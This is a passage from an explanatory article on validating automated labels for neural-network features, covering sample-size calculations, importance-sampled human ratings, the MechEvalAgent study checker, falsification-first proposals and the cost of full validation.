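A researcher who first narrows the candidates to five therefore needs about 1,600 scorings on fresh data, compared with 662,000 to test every candidate. The candidates can share the same examples, so narrowing them first mostly reduces the number of calls to the scorer.

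The 1,600 scorings don't include those used to select the finalists, and selection can take many more if good labels are rare. Suppose one of 1,000 labels has a balanced accuracy of 0.6 and the rest are no better than guessing. If the researcher chooses the five finalists by their scores on 50 examples, the good label has about a one in eight chance of being among them. With 300 examples per label, the chance is about 80%, but selection takes 300,000 scorings. Starting with better candidates, or dropping the worst ones in stages, reduces that number.

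The formula assumes that the examples are independent, half of them active and half inactive. If each document supplied five passages whose results had a correlation of 0.2, five finalists would need about 578 passages each instead of 321. The candidates don't have to be independent, because dividing the 5% among them is valid even if they are paraphrases of one another.

Requiring a balanced accuracy above 0.5 is also a low standard, and a higher one doesn't necessarily require more data. With five finalists, only about 173 examples each are needed to distinguish a balanced accuracy of 0.9 from 0.8, because scores vary less when most answers are right.

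### Cheaper ratings from people

All these calculations treat the scorer's answers as correct. Checking them against human judgement is slow and expensive, especially for rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 100 images has a 90% chance of containing no examples of it.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used importance sampling to evaluate explanations of neurons in image networks. This matched the accuracy of random sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels. Their method mostly picks images that strongly activate the neuron and that an image-recognition model scores as likely to contain the concept. To keep the estimate valid for the whole dataset, it gives less weight to images that were more likely to be picked. For example, an image with 500 times its normal chance of selection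 gets 1/500 of the normal weight.

Paid raters also make mistakes, about 13% of the time in this study. If a concept is in 1% of images, wrong "yes" answers outnumber right ones by about 15 to 1. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with the initial probability that an image contains the concept. Starting from 1%, one "yes" raises the probability to only 6%, and three out of three raise it to 75%. This reduced the number of ratings by a further factor of about five, and the estimated cost of their full comparison fell from $108,000 to $720.

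The researchers tested the real raters on only five neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards. Activations are just as easy to compute for language model features, so the method could work there too, but this is untested. Sampling by activation alone also worked much better than random sampling, which would help when no low-compute model can recognise the concept.

### Checking the study and attacking the claim

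An explanation can also be wrong because the code that produced its score was wrong. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, which was built to find such errors in interpretability research. It reads a study's plan, report, code and data, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the findings hold for new examples or another model. It completes a fixed checklist three times, and an item passes only if it passes all three times.

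Bai and colleagues tried MechEvalAgent on 30 studies. Agents produced 20 of them, half as replications of published work and half on open questions, and people wrote the other ten. MechEvalAgent agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 problems the judges had found, plus 51 they had missed. Agreement fell to about 45% when it could not run code, or when it had only the written report. In one replication, the original agent reported a score of 0.66 for a circuit, but rerunning the experiment gave 0.72 because that agent had used only some of the examples.

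The evidence is still limited. The judges were three of the paper's own authors, and each study had only one judge. Because only about 27% of the consistency checks failed, an evaluator that passed every check might agree with the judges nearly three quarters of the time. A study can also pass with a false explanation if its code runs correctly and its test is too weak.

Fa and Culjak propose a more adversarial check, which they call a falsification-first standard. Under it, anyone who uses an agent to support a claim without running a new experiment should also have the agent try to refute the claim, and should publish those attempts with the result. They argue that agents have made analysis so easy that there is little excuse for skipping this step. They also suggest that journals require code that reviewers can attack with their own agents.

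Their main evidence that this is feasible is POPPER, an earlier system that designs a series of tests for a hypothesis. It converts each test's p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. In that case, the product of the e-values from successive tests has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Three tests with e-values of 4, 0.8 and 7, for example, give a product of 22.4. An agent can therefore decide after each test whether to run another, without raising the risk of a false positive. According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER was about as good as PhD-level bioinformaticians at validating hypotheses, and much faster. However, it only analyses existing databases, and it has reported gene regulation where there was none.

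Fa and Culjak go further in their own proposal, calling for new experiments that could distinguish between competing explanations. This is difficult in biology, where an agent usually has no laboratory. Interpretability agents can intervene on the network directly, so they should be able to meet this standard more easily. Fa and Culjak did not test whether the standard reduces false claims.

### Is full validation worth the cost?

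A pipeline can label millions of features, and running every step on each label would take a lot of compute. By the formula above, keeping the chance of even one false acceptance below 5% across 1.5 million labels would take about 1,100 examples per label, or 1.7 billion scorings in total.

Few uses require such a guarantee. To find out how good a pipeline is, a developer can validate a random sample of its labels. A sample of 400 features gives the share of labels that pass to within about five percentage points, and scoring each feature on 210 examples takes 84,000 calls in total. The sample doesn't show which of the other labels are wrong, so anyone who relies on a particular label still has to test it.

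Some controls may also be too strict. Labels for a random network's features can be true, so step 5 is appropriate only for testing whether training produced the feature. Using it to test whether a label describes the feature would reject correct labels. The threshold in step 4 could be too strict as well, because the shuffled explanation may come from a closely related feature and deserve a fairly good score.

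For other purposes, a rough label is enough. Someone who searches a million features for those related to medicine can look at the results and discard the mistakes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from strict testing for this reason, along with studies of how useful explanations are to people. A rough label becomes risky when someone uses it for another purpose, such as deciding which features to switch off to stop a model from giving dangerous advice. Storing a list of completed checks with each label would let the next user see which ones are missing.
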